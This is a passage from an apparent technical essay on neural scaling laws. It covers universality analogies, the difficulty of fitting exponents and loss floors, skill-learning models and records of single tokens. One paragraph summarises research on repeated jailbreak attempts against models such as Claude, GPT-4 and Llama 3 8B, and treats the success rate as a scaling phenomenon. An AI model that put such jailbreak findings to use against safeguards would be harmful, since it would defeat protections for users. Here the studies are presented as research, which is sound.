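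- Apart from its mean, a step distribution contributes only one number to the limit, its variance. A single-skill curve also contributes only one number, the weighted integral that sets the height of the power law.
- The central limit theorem fails when the variance is infinite, and the result about skills fails when the integral diverges.
- Other details fade as the sum grows. The skewness of a total of n steps falls as n^−1/2. The gap of about half a percent between matched abrupt and exponential learners shrinks to about a tenth of that after a hundred times as much training.

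The exponents, however, differ in how much they depend on the underlying distribution. The spread of a total of n steps grows as n^1/2 for every step distribution with finite variance, so this exponent can't be used to distinguish between those distributions. The exponent for skills, α/(1+α), depends directly on the skills' frequencies. This is more like the generalized central limit theorem for steps of infinite variance, where the growth of the total depends on how heavy the tail of the step distribution is.

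Neither theorem involves a critical point. Machta and colleagues explain that the diffusion equation works because fluctuations are large only on the microscopic scale, whereas near a critical point they are large on every scale. The spins in a magnet influence their neighbours, and at the critical point this influence spreads across the lattice, but the skills in the sum do not influence each other. Raju and colleagues note that the renormalization group covers the central limit theorem too, so it applies to both cases. The magnet is remarkable because detail fades even though its parts interact strongly.

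Relying on a theorem about sums mostly helps the case for underdetermination, because anyone can check the theorem without accepting an analogy with magnets. But if real skills build on one another, the theorem no longer applies, and someone would have to work out which details still affect the aggregate curve when skills interact.

### An exponent can still identify the class

Even if the analogy were perfect, a loss exponent could still show which class a system belongs to, though not which member of the class it is. Measuring β = 0.326, for example, rules out a two-dimensional film but doesn't distinguish xenon from a magnet. Similarly, if the skill account is correct, we can infer from a data exponent how quickly skill frequencies fall off, but not how each skill is learned.

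Universality classes are harder to tell apart when their exponents are close. Batterman reproduces exponents that Kadanoff published in 1971: 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, 0.359 for superfluid helium, and 0.315 for the standard model of a three-dimensional uniaxial magnet. Batterman puts them all in one class, within experimental error. The modern classification puts helium, whose order parameter has two components and whose exponent is close to 0.35, in a separate class. The 1971 value for carbon dioxide is therefore closer to the value for helium than to the value for the magnet model, even though carbon dioxide and the magnet model share the same exponent.

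When a measured exponent was too imprecise to identify a universality class, physicists could use better measurements and an independent argument from symmetry, and they had only a few classes to choose from. The skill account allows a continuous range of α, so each value is in effect its own class, and an imprecise exponent leaves many of them open. Neural scaling also lacks an argument, like the one from symmetry, that would assign a network to a class before anyone measured its loss.

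### A renormalization group for wide networks

Peraza Coppola and colleagues worked out a renormalization group for one family of networks. They began with very wide networks that behave like kernel regression, with eigenvalues that fall as k^−(1+α). They treated the modes with the smallest eigenvalues as the fine detail and removed them one thin slice at a time, down to the last mode that a network can learn from D examples:

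k = (D/κ)^(1/(1+α))

where κ is the strength of the noise in training. The quantization model has the same formula for the number of skills learned, with the threshold τ in place of κ, although nothing in these networks is a separate skill.

They then added a weak interaction between the modes, which could represent finite width or a different loss function. With little data, the interaction changed the slope of the loss curve. As the amount of data grew, curves with and without it approached the same power law. Physicists would still call the interaction relevant, because it gets stronger as modes are removed. But with more data the network can learn more modes, so fewer have to be removed and the interaction grows less.

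But its effect on the loss fades very slowly. In their main example, with α = 0.2, the leading term falls as D^−0.17 and the largest correction as D^−0.33. The correction's relative size therefore falls only as D^−0.17, and cutting it to a tenth takes about a million times as much data. A network's loss could follow an apparently clean power law over the whole measured range and still be far from the universal one.

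The theory also differs from the usual picture of a magnet. Its modes have no neighbours, so each can interact with every other, and an interaction can grow at a range of rates under rescaling instead of a single one. The equations change with scale, so they have no conventional fixed point like the one that governs a three-dimensional magnet. With more data, the networks approach a Gaussian process, in which the modes don't interact. This attempt to make the analogy exact therefore also ends closer to the central limit theorem than to criticality.

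With enough data, the interaction in this theory stops mattering, but the exponents still depend on the spectrum of the data and on the target function. Liu and Gore expect almost the reverse, that details of the data mainly affect the coefficients. The two theories could both be right about different networks, since the first theory's calculation assumes weak interactions and a squared-error loss, whereas Liu and Gore's mechanisms depend on strongly non-linear softmax functions. But the label "universal" doesn't specify which details a loss curve hides, and the two theories disagree about which ones it does.

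### Collapse of whole training curves

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that resembles Guggenheim's plot. The team trained transformers of about 10 million to 80 million parameters on computer-generated images and on chess games, each for the length that makes the best use of computing power at its size. They subtracted the floor from every loss curve, then divided the excess loss by its final value and the training time by its total. The rescaled curves for all sizes fell onto a single curve. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves for different sizes differed less late in training than repeat runs of a single model with different random seeds.

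For a constant learning rate, a short derivation explains the collapse. Suppose that the excess loss is D^−μ + N^−ν in suitable units. At the best training length for each size, the data term is r = ν/μ times the size term. After a fraction x of the run, the normalized excess loss is

ℓ(x) = (r·x^−μ + 1)/(r + 1)

and N has dropped out. Any mechanism that produces two added power laws will therefore produce a collapse. With a decaying learning rate the curves are no longer power laws, and the researchers used a model of the noise in training to explain why they still coincide.

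Different mechanisms can produce the same collapsed curve. In the quantization model with α = 0.5, the exponents μ and ν are 1/3 and 1/2, and r is 1.5. If every network trains for 3.4 times its best length, the data term shrinks by a factor of 1.5 and the curve becomes (x^−1/3 + 1)/2. A learner with both exponents equal to 1/3, as Liu and Gore propose, follows exactly this curve when trained for its own best length.

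The learners do differ in how fast the best training length grows with network size N. It grows as N^(ν/μ), which is N^1.5 in the quantization model with α = 0.5 and N^1 in the other case. For the chess models, Qiu and colleagues estimated N^1.02. The quantization model could match this only with α near 0.02, and doubling the network would then cut the excess loss by little more than 1%. This evidence against the simple skill account comes entirely from comparing network sizes, since the shape of the collapsed curve adds nothing to it.

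The collapse is also narrower than Guggenheim's. His curve fit eight substances, whereas each of these fits different sizes of one kind of network, trained the same way on the same data. A different learning-rate schedule produced a different curve. The collapse even failed when the training settings weren't adjusted properly for size. In one test, simple networks of different widths had the same learning rate, and their normalized curves separated even at small sizes where the final losses barely changed. Collapse is therefore a sensitive check that networks of different sizes train alike, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is irrelevant.

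### Do the coefficients identify the mechanism?

Liu and Gore argue that researchers should now study the coefficients c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ, which set the sizes of the training-time, width and depth terms. There is some support for this in physics, where critical temperatures and the scale factors in Batterman's example differ between materials in the same universality class and so carry information about microscopic detail.

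A coefficient, however, is a single number with many possible causes. Liu and Gore derive the coefficient for data from the one for training time. With a constant learning rate η and batches of B tokens, their relation becomes

c_D = c_τ·(B/η)^(1/3)

Making batches eight times as large would double c_D without changing the text or what the network computes. If the learning rate also rises as the square root of the batch size, a common rule, c_D still grows by 41%. Liu and Gore suspect that large batches partly explain the high c_D of the Pythia models. They also point to Muon, a newer optimizer that appears to speed up training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same.

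Coefficients can also hide behind one another. If the size and data terms both have exponents of 1/3, the loss of the best network for each amount of computing power is

L = L∞ + c_C/compute^(1/6)

where c_C depends only on the product of c_N and c_D. Doubling c_N and halving c_D leaves this curve unchanged, although the best number of training tokens per parameter, (c_D/c_N)³, falls by a factor of 64. At the optimum, the training, width and depth terms always stand in the ratio 3:2:1, whatever the coefficients are. A developer who trains only the best network at each budget could not separate them from the loss alone.

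Experiments away from the optimum can separate the mechanisms, but not always easily. The best ratio of width to depth is c_m/(2c_ℓ), or about 64 for the Chinchilla models. By Liu and Gore's formulas, a network with twice that ratio has an excess loss only about 3% higher at the same size and amount of data. A difference that small is hard to distinguish from errors in the fitted floor, and the estimates of the coefficients c_m and c_ℓ have large uncertainties. The coefficients vary between model families, but Liu and Gore call the variation modest given those uncertainties.

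Controlled changes would be more informative than comparisons between model families. Liu and Gore expect feature frequencies to affect c_m, and layer design, such as the choice of activation function, to affect c_ℓ. Changing one of these at a time could show whether each coefficient responds as its proposed mechanism predicts. If a coefficient responded to a factor that should not affect it under that mechanism, this would count against the mechanism, even if the exponent stayed at its predicted value.

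All of this assumes that the exponents are fixed. If the true data exponent were 0.28 and someone fitted the curve with 1/3, the fitted coefficient would have to rise by about 44% for every thousandfold increase in data. Two model families with identical learning mechanisms but different training lengths would then appear to have different coefficients.

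## What fitted exponents can and cannot settle

Researchers estimate a scaling exponent from at most a few hundred training runs, together with a loss floor that none of those runs has reached. Errors in the fitted constants can offset one another, so a curve can fit well even when its exponent is wrong. Before using the exponent to test a mechanism, researchers need to know how much it can vary without making the fit much worse.

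### The floor can absorb an error in the exponent

Suppose the loss is exactly R^−0.2, with no floor, and the training runs cover two decades, from R = 1 to R = 100. A curve with an exponent of 0.3 and a floor of 0.21 stays within about 0.02 of it over that whole range:

| R | R^−0.2 | 0.21 + 0.81·R^−0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.020 |
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.616 |
| 100 | 0.398 | 0.413 |
| 10,000 (beyond the data) | 0.158 | 0.261 |

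To see why the match is so close, let x be ln R measured from the middle of the range. The curve L∞ + C·e^−αx has slope −αC and curvature α²C at the middle. Whatever the exponent, a fit can choose L∞ and C to match the observed height and slope, so a second exponent α′ shows up only in the curvature. The gap between the two curves is roughly

½·αC·(α′ − α)·x²

Here αC is 0.126 and the range ends at x = ±2.3, so the gap there is 0.033. Shifting one curve by half that amount reduces the gap to at most about 0.017 across the range. The gap grows with the square of the range, so runs spanning four decades would make it roughly four times as large. Testing the fits on a larger run held back from fitting would also show which curve is wrong, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends such tests.

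Fitting a loss curve without a floor is the same as fixing the floor at zero. Barkeshli and colleagues found that this can understate exponents more than twofold. In their example of six Pythia models, adding a floor nearly doubled the parameter exponent and cut the mean squared error almost tenfold. Michaud and colleagues fitted these models without a floor and got an exponent of 0.083, which is therefore probably about half the exponent of the loss above the floor.

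A floor in the wrong place also distorts the exponent. If the assumed floor is too low by δ, an excess of e looks like e + δ, and the apparent exponent at that point is

α·e/(e + δ)

In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the loss of a network with 10 billion parameters is 0.16 nats above the floor, and the true exponent is 0.34. A 0.05-nat error in the floor would change the estimated exponent to 0.26 if the floor were set too low, or to 0.49 if it were set too high.

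Locating the floor that precisely takes a lot of compute. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls it the hardest parameter to identify, because it requires runs in which the network, the dataset and the training time are all large at once. *Skaling* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by subtracting the losses of pairs of runs, which cancels the floor, and fitting the exponents to the differences. This weights the runs differently and reduced most of the extrapolation errors of the Chinchilla formula, but it adds no information about curvature, so the two curves in the table would still be hard to tell apart.

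The choice of formula can also change the estimated floor. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 runs. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of about 0.22, with a mean relative error of 1.03%. A more flexible formula from the Farseer project gave a floor of zero, with an error of 0.82%. The two formulas predict almost the same loss, 0.282 and 0.279, for a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The Farseer formula fits better, but its floor is probably less accurate. A floor of zero would mean that code is perfectly predictable from its context, which is hard to believe because programmers choose names and comments freely.

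### What the Chinchilla refit changed

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI recovered 245 losses from a published plot by Hoffmann and colleagues, reading each loss from the colour of its point to within about 0.01. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The parameter exponent hardly changed, from 0.339 to 0.348. But the data exponent rose from 0.285 to 0.366, and the floor rose with it, from 1.69 to 1.82 nats. These are the two quantities that can compensate for each other. For a network of a billion parameters, the fits predict:

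| Training tokens | Original fit (nats) | Refit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 2.762 | 2.765 |
| 50 billion | 2.421 | 2.429 |
| 500 billion | 2.244 | 2.284 |
| Unlimited | 2.053 | 2.174 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Changing the data exponent by more than a quarter moves the predicted loss by less than 0.01 nats between 5 and 50 billion tokens, and by 0.04 nats at 500 billion.

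The data are still enough to distinguish these fits, since the refit's likelihood advantage over 240 runs was far too large to be chance. The original fit was worse because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the objective so small that the optimizer stopped before it had converged. Rounding the exponent from 0.285 to 0.28 in the published formula also inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

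The early stop also made the result look more precise than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating optimal model size to compute. Besiroglu estimates that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that when several sets of parameters fit equally well, the optimizer also affects which set is reported, so a theorist who uses a published exponent also inherits the choices of whoever ran the fit.

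The refit's standard errors are 0.02 for each exponent and 0.03 for the floor. These assume the formula is right, but different formulas give very different exponents on the same data. *Practical Scaling Laws* fitted the Chinchilla runs with a formula that has two terms that depend on the amount of data, one of which also depends on network size. The exponents in those terms were 0.182 and 1.295, neither close to 0.285 or 0.366.

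### Do two exponents do better than one?

A single fitted exponent rules out very little, because most theories have a free quantity that can be adjusted to match it. The exponents for model size (α_N) and dataset size (α_D) together are a harder test if one free quantity has to account for both. In the skill account, the skill frequencies determine both exponents, which gives α_D = α_N/(1+α_N). The manifold and spectral accounts, in their simplest forms, give α_D = α_N.

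| Experiment | Measured α_N | α_D predicted from skills | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, no floor | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, web text | 0.354 | 0.261 | 0.511 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, adjacent-token text | 0.977 | 0.494 | 0.547 |

The skill account does fairly well against the original Chinchilla exponents, missing by 0.03. Against the refit, which uses a subset of the same runs, it misses by 0.11, or nearly five standard errors if the errors in the two exponents are independent. The simple skill account also requires α_D to be smaller than α_N, but in the refit it is slightly larger. A theorist testing this relation in 2023 would have found encouraging support, partly because the optimizer used in the original fit stopped early.

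The refitted exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are consistent with being equal, since they differ by less than one standard error of the difference. They are also consistent with the one-third law, although the data exponent is 1.6 standard errors from one third. The two exponents therefore count against one theory but are compatible with at least three others.

The other rows give less support for equal exponents. On web text, the two-layer transformers had a data exponent well above their parameter exponent, while on adjacent-token text the data exponent was little more than half the parameter exponent. No fixed increasing function relating the two exponents can fit both results, because α_N nearly triples between them while α_D hardly changes. The experiments also differed in passage length, batch size and weight initialization, so the data may not fully explain the difference.

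### Learning one skill after another

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a change that would reconcile the skill account with the refit. They trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. If learning time were inversely proportional to a task's frequency, the rarer task should have taken ten times as long. It took only about twice as long, and its rapid progress began just as the network finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect.

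They suggest that the optimizer is the cause. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill improves slowly from the start because its gradient is weak. A sign-based optimizer uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, so it moves every parameter by the same amount. Until the network learns the common skill, that skill's gradient determines nearly all the signs. After that, the rare skill's gradient determines them, and the rare skill improves at full speed. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, behaves in a way that falls between the two.

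In the idealized version, called the domino model, every skill takes the same time t₀ once its turn comes:

1. After S steps the network has learned n = S/t₀ skills.
2. The excess loss is still proportional to n^−α.
3. Substituting gives an excess loss proportional to S^−α, so α_S = α = α_N.

In single-pass training D is proportional to S, and the predicted data exponent becomes 0.348 instead of 0.258, against a measured 0.366.

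The derivation assumes that each skill is far more common than the next. But the frequencies that would give α_N = 0.348 fall as k^−1.348, which makes the second skill 39% as common as the first and the eleventh 88% as common as the tenth. Liu and colleagues saw the domino effect clearly only for steep distributions and the first few skills. They also trained networks on the 500-task parity problem with four settings of Adam. The exponents for the best-performing settings tended to fall between the original and domino predictions, and no setting matched the domino relation exactly. They say they do not claim the domino model fully describes scaling.

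This is a case of holist underdetermination, in which a failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong. The relation between α_D and α_N depends on two assumptions, that skill frequencies are Zipfian and that learning time varies with frequency in a particular way. When the relation failed, only the second assumption was revised. If learning time can vary as any power p^−β of a skill's frequency p, then β = 0.89 reproduces the original Chinchilla exponents and β = 0.71 reproduces the refit. Because a free β can fit either pair of exponents, neither pair tests the skill account.

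An adjustment made to save a theory is still useful if it makes new predictions, and this one makes two. The first is that changing the optimizer should change α_S, with plain gradient descent returning it to α/(1+α). The parity experiments do show exponents shifting with Adam's settings. The second is that rarer skills need fewer examples. The number of relevant examples a network has seen when it learns skill k is proportional to k·p_k, or k^−α. With α = 0.348, the hundredth skill would need only a fifth as many as the first. This trend must end at some point in single-pass training, because the network has to see a skill at least once to learn it, but anyone who can count the examples could test the prediction well before that limit.

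Another of the group's models casts doubt on inferring skill frequencies from α_N. It represents each skill as a random direction in parameter space, with more skills than dimensions, so learning one skill disturbs others. With 1,000 skills and frequencies falling as 1/k, the parameter exponent α_N was about 0.34, whereas the quantization and domino models both predict zero. So even if we knew that a network learns Zipfian skills, we could not tell from an exponent of 0.34 whether their frequencies fall as k^−1.34 or k^−1.

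### How size and data combine

More information may lie in how the two limits interact. Let X be the excess loss of a network of size N with unlimited data, and Y the excess loss of an unlimited network with D tokens. Researchers have combined them in three main ways:

- The bottleneck formula takes the larger of X and Y.
- The additive formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues used, takes X + Y.
- Kaplan and colleagues' nested formula is [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D, where N_c and D_c are constants. They applied it to the total loss, since they had no floor.

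All three belong to one family:

(X^(1/q) + Y^(1/q))^q

Setting q = 1 gives the additive formula, setting q = α_D gives the nested one, and as q approaches zero the result approaches the larger term alone, which is the bottleneck formula. *Skaling* adds a floor and fits the outer exponent q to the data. The three formulas nearly agree when one of X and Y is much larger than the other, and they differ most where X = Y. There the bottleneck formula gives X, the additive formula gives 2X, and the nested formula gives 2^α_D·X, which is 1.07X with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.095 and 1.29X with an exponent of 0.366.

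The quantization model implies the bottleneck formula, because a network learns only as many skills as both its size and its data allow. The spectral account works similarly, with modes in place of skills. The additive formula suits theories in which separate defects each add to the loss. Liu and Gore obtain it by adding the leading term from each of their mechanisms and treating interactions as smaller corrections, so they expect it to hold only for large, well-trained models. Kaplan and colleagues chose the nested formula so that the loss would have a smooth expansion in 1/D when D is large. At a fixed network size, the loss therefore approaches its limit as 1/D under the nested formula and as D^−α_D under the additive one.

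The loss at the corner where X = Y can reveal something about the shape of the single-skill curve, which does not appear in either limit. Suppose a network has room for exactly n skills and α = 1. The excess loss is then the total frequency of the skills that do not fit, plus the unlearned portion of those that do. At the corner this comes to 1.00X for skills learned in one step, 1.21X for exponential learning and 1.36X for learning as 1/(1+u). A grid of runs in N and D therefore contains information that separate sweeps lose. However, capacity that runs out gradually would also round the corner, and the two causes could not be distinguished from the loss alone.

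Existing fits suggest the additive formula is not quite right. Barkeshli and colleagues used a small neural network and a kernel method to interpolate the losses in the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and found that either one nearly halved the formula's error on held-out runs. When they fitted a separate power law in D for each network size, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41, whereas the additive formula requires the same exponent at every size. They also object that the formula lacks theoretical support and conflicts with some solvable models.

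A coupled formula would produce this sort of variation. Small networks reach their limit sooner, so more of their curve lies in the 1/D part, and a fit should give them higher exponents. But separate fits have many more parameters, and in each fit a change in the floor can partly offset a change in the exponent, so some of the spread may be noise. Rejecting the additive formula also would not establish the bottleneck formula, because most of the family lies between them.

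Choosing among the formulas also depends on which runs someone has paid for. If every network gets 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and the additive formula becomes

L = L∞ + A·N^−α_N + B·20^−α_D·N^−α_D

With exponents as close as 0.348 and 0.366, the last two terms look like a single power law. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) analyses the same problem for a related nested formula. When all runs use the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the size and data constants become nearly impossible to separate, although the floor remains identifiable. Developers mostly train near the ratio they believe is best, so their product runs are poorly suited to separating these constants.

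### Two theories of the same data exponent

Two theories published in 2026 give different data exponents for transformers trained on ordinary text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* uses how fast correlations and entropy change with distance in the text to predict exponents of 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for Wikipedia articles. Liu and Gore argue that the exponent is one-third regardless of the text.

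The evidence for the first theory goes beyond two matching slopes. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the loss separately for predictions based on each number n of preceding tokens. Their theory predicts that these curves will coincide if the loss is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of data is divided by n^(2β), where γ and β are the decay exponents of entropy and correlation. The curves did coincide, and in most cases the match got visibly worse when the researchers moved either exponent outside a narrow range. Several quite different kinds of model also gave consistent values of γ, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. An accidental agreement between two overall slopes would not produce all of these results.

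The best evidence for the one-third law is that free fits to four Pythia models gave exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. Liu and Gore also cite both Chinchilla data exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, as close to one-third. The 0.28 deserves little weight because it came from a fit that had not converged. If 0.28 and 0.37 both count as agreement, so do the predictions of many rival accounts. One rival, the skill account with α = 0.5, gives exactly one-third.

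Part of the disagreement may come from the loss floor, which Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract when they fitted γ and rescaled the loss. If the loss above the floor fell with an exponent of one-third, a measured slope of 0.141 would mean that this excess made up 42% of the total loss, and a slope of 0.185 would mean 56%. Neither share is far-fetched, though in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit the excess is only 17% of the loss for a billion-parameter network with unlimited data.

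This does not establish the one-third law, because subtracting a floor would also raise γ, and therefore the exponent the other theory predicts from γ and β. With β unchanged, that prediction would reach one-third if γ were about 0.59 for TinyStories and 0.63 for Wikipedia, roughly double the reported values. Both theories would then predict the same exponent for these texts, so measuring it could not distinguish between them.

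The theories also concern different resources. Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate model on each amount of data, in a regime where only the data limited performance. The one-third law concerns training time weighted by the learning rate. Liu and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's 0.28 partly to learning-rate schedules that kept this weighted time from being proportional to the amount of data. Even so, the theories can't both hold indefinitely. A single pass over D tokens cannot beat the best result the same kind of network could achieve with those tokens. If the best achievable excess loss fell only as D^(−0.15), the excess loss after a single pass could not keep falling as D^(−1/3).

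Liu and Gore propose that the theories describe different stages of training, with the text setting the exponent until predictions become peaked. This would avoid the conflict and is consistent with the Pythia runs, whose early checkpoints do not follow the one-third law.

The proposal has an advantage over most reconciliations because the boundary between its stages is measurable. For independent, normally distributed logits over a language model's vocabulary, Liu and colleagues put the boundary at a standard deviation of about 4.55. Matching the entropy of text would take a standard deviation of at least 6.87. The standard deviation is supposed to grow as the cube root of training time, so going from 4.55 to 6.87 would take only a 3.4-fold increase in training time. A theory meant to cover most of a long training run needs a much wider range. The true range could be much wider, because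 real logits are not independent and many tokens are far more predictable than average.

Training on TinyStories well past the present range, with enough data to locate the loss floor, would test the idea. The exponent of the excess loss should rise from about 0.19 to 0.33 as the spread of the logits crosses the boundary. If the exponent stays near 0.19 after the crossing, the two theories are competing explanations.

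## What records of single tokens, tasks and training runs add

An average can follow a power law even when none of the individual curves in it does. Researchers found two such cases by examining the individual records, one in people practising a task and one in language models repeatedly attempting a problem. Individual records of pretraining loss also exist, but they are harder to interpret.

### The power law of practice

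People get faster at a task with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom compared two formulas for this speed-up in 15 experiments, on tasks ranging from motor skills to problem solving. After N trials, the part of the response time that practice can remove falls either as a power law, N^−r, or as an exponential, e^−rN. They averaged each data set over its participants, and the power law fitted better in all 15. Psychologists came to call it the power law of practice and built theories to explain it. One such theory, instance theory, derives the law from a race between stored memories.

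If learning is exponential, every trial removes the same fraction of the remaining excess time. Under a power law, the fraction removed on trial N is about r/N, so it shrinks with practice. But the fraction also shrinks when exponential learners with different rates are averaged. Suppose half the participants remove 10% of their remaining excess on each trial and the other half remove 1%. The average excess falls by 5.5% on the first trial but by only 1.1% on the fifty-first, because by then the fast learners have almost no excess left.

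Anderson (1999), whose own theory of cognition relied on the power law, had noted this objection. The following year, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted the formulas to each participant and condition separately in 17 data sets. The exponential fitted better in most cases, so they proposed abandoning the power law.

Their result had two possible flaws. The exponential might have won because it is the more flexible formula, and both formulas assume that learning is fastest at the start. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, reanalysed the same data with a criterion that estimates how well each formula would predict new observations. They also added a delay parameter τ, which changes the exponential to

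(τ + 1)/(τ + e^rN)

With a large τ the curve is S-shaped. It starts with a plateau, falls quickly and then levels off. An exponential form did best in 15 of the 17 data sets, and in 11 of those it included a delay. The delayed power law did best in the other two, both from mental arithmetic, though one was almost a tie. The ordinary power law did not do best in any. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* still uses the power function, while noting that others have reported exponential curves for individuals.

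The individual curve still did not settle how people learn. Psychologists attribute the S-shape to a switch from working out an answer to remembering it. In one theory the two methods race on every trial, and in another the learner uses one or the other with some probability. In another data set that Evans and colleagues examined, 71% of the practice series had sharp transitions, and in about half of all series the learner sometimes went back to the slow method after the transition. The delayed exponential fitted those series badly. A smooth curve for one person can therefore hide a mixture of two methods that is visible only in the separate trials.

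### Repeated attempts at a problem

A language model given k attempts at a problem succeeds if any attempt is right. Two groups reported in 2024 that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of k. One group used mathematics and coding problems, and the other used jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that the failure rate on any single problem should fall exponentially with the number of attempts, not as a power law. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, all k of them fail with probability (1 − q)^k. The researchers confirmed the exponential decline for Pythia models on each of 128 mathematics problems, and for models including Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini on each of 159 harmful prompts.

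The power law comes from the spread of difficulty. Let f(q) be the density of problems with success probability q, and suppose that near zero it behaves like C·q^(b−1). For large k, the average failure rate, which is then almost equal to the negative log of the average success rate, is

∫ (1 − q)^k·f(q) dq ≈ C·∫ e^−kq·q^(b−1) dq = C·Γ(b)·k^−b

where Γ is the gamma function, here just a constant. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). After 99 attempts it is 1%, and very hard problems account for most of it. A problem with q = 0.05 has less than a 1% chance of surviving 99 attempts, whereas one with q = 0.001 has a 91% chance.

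Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k with exponent b implies that the density of hard problems scales as q^(b−1) near q = 0. Unlike with loss curves, the aggregate exponent here identifies the distribution of difficulty, because the shape of each problem's curve is known in advance.

The explanation also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, whose jailbreak success rate rose faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded against that model within the available attempts, so there was no tail of very hard prompts to slow the rise in the average. In tests on synthetic data with a known exponent, estimating b from the distribution of q gave about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the aggregate.

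Nobody can measure a success probability much smaller than one over the number of attempts, so for the hardest problems the researchers had to assume a family of distributions and fit it to the share of problems that were never solved. The exponential for single problems follows mathematically from the independence of the attempts, but nothing comparable guarantees how the loss on one token falls during pretraining.

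### Losses on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens in seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embedding tables. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes.

The distribution of losses in language also differed from the one in their sparse parity task, forming a single broad distribution instead of two clusters. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but they contributed little to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats.

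A single cluster counts against the simplest quantization model, in which every unlearned skill adds the same amount to the loss. Discrete skills could still produce a single cluster if they added many different amounts, which would fill the gap between the clusters that the simplest model predicts.

These curves are also coarse. The seven models increase in size by an average factor of about 2.6 from one to the next, so a drop between two neighbours could be sudden or spread over the whole interval. A training run with many saved checkpoints gives a much finer record.

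### Gradual tokens and the many-skill reply

Michaud and colleagues suggested that the loss on some tokens falls gradually because predicting them takes many skills. Borrowing from genetics, they call a token monogenic if its loss depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. To predict the last word of a sentence about a chemical reaction, for example, a model may need some knowledge of grammar, chemistry and the writer's style. If models acquire these skills at different sizes, the loss on that word falls in several small steps as size increases.

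This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. A token whose loss drops sharply counts as monogenic, and one whose loss declines gradually counts as polygenic. Enough small steps can reproduce any falling curve, for the same reason that step learners with adjustable frequencies can reproduce any aggregate curve. Michaud conceded in a January 2026 essay that the reply could protect the theory from refutation.

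The reply becomes testable if tokens share skills. Learning a skill that helps on thousands of tokens should lower the loss on all of them at the same point in training, however many other skills those tokens need. An experimenter could therefore look for groups of tokens whose losses drop together, even without knowing what the skills are.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a way to look for them. Training moves a network's parameters in many directions at once. If Δθ is the movement between two checkpoints, the change in the loss on an example x is approximately

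Σ_b (b·∇L(x))·(b·Δθ)

where the sum runs over a set of perpendicular directions b in parameter space, and ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on x. Each term is the part of the change that came from moving along one direction. Adding up a direction's terms over training, with a correction for curvature, gives each example a separate loss curve for that direction. The researchers chose directions in which the loss surface curved most strongly at successive checkpoints, and then grouped examples whose curves changed together.

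The researchers tested the method on a model learning to add two three-digit numbers. When they grouped the ordinary loss curves, the groups reflected the position of the digit being predicted but not whether the sum required a carry. Groups made from the curves for single directions reflected both. The researchers knew which sums needed a carry and could check the groups, so this is good, direct evidence that the loss on one token can combine several skills.

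The method is less informative about whether a skill arrives suddenly. It dates the start of a breakthrough to the point where the curve's slope changes most, and even a very smooth curve has such a point. The result also depends on the directions chosen, because a different set would divide the same total change differently. English text has no list of skills prepared beforehand, so someone has to look at a group of tokens and judge whether they have anything in common.

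### Fitting a learning time to every token

In the largest test so far, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the losses of individual validation tokens in more than 110 training runs. They wanted to determine whether the power law comes from the overall course of training, from tokens that each follow a power law, or from tokens learned at different times.

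| What varied | Runs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | one main run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model | up to 300 billion tokens |
| Training data | 50, with a 290-million-parameter model | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60, each on 10 billion tokens | about 400 million to 6 billion parameters |

They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token:

ℓ(a) = ℓ_post + Δ/(1 + e^λ(a − τ))

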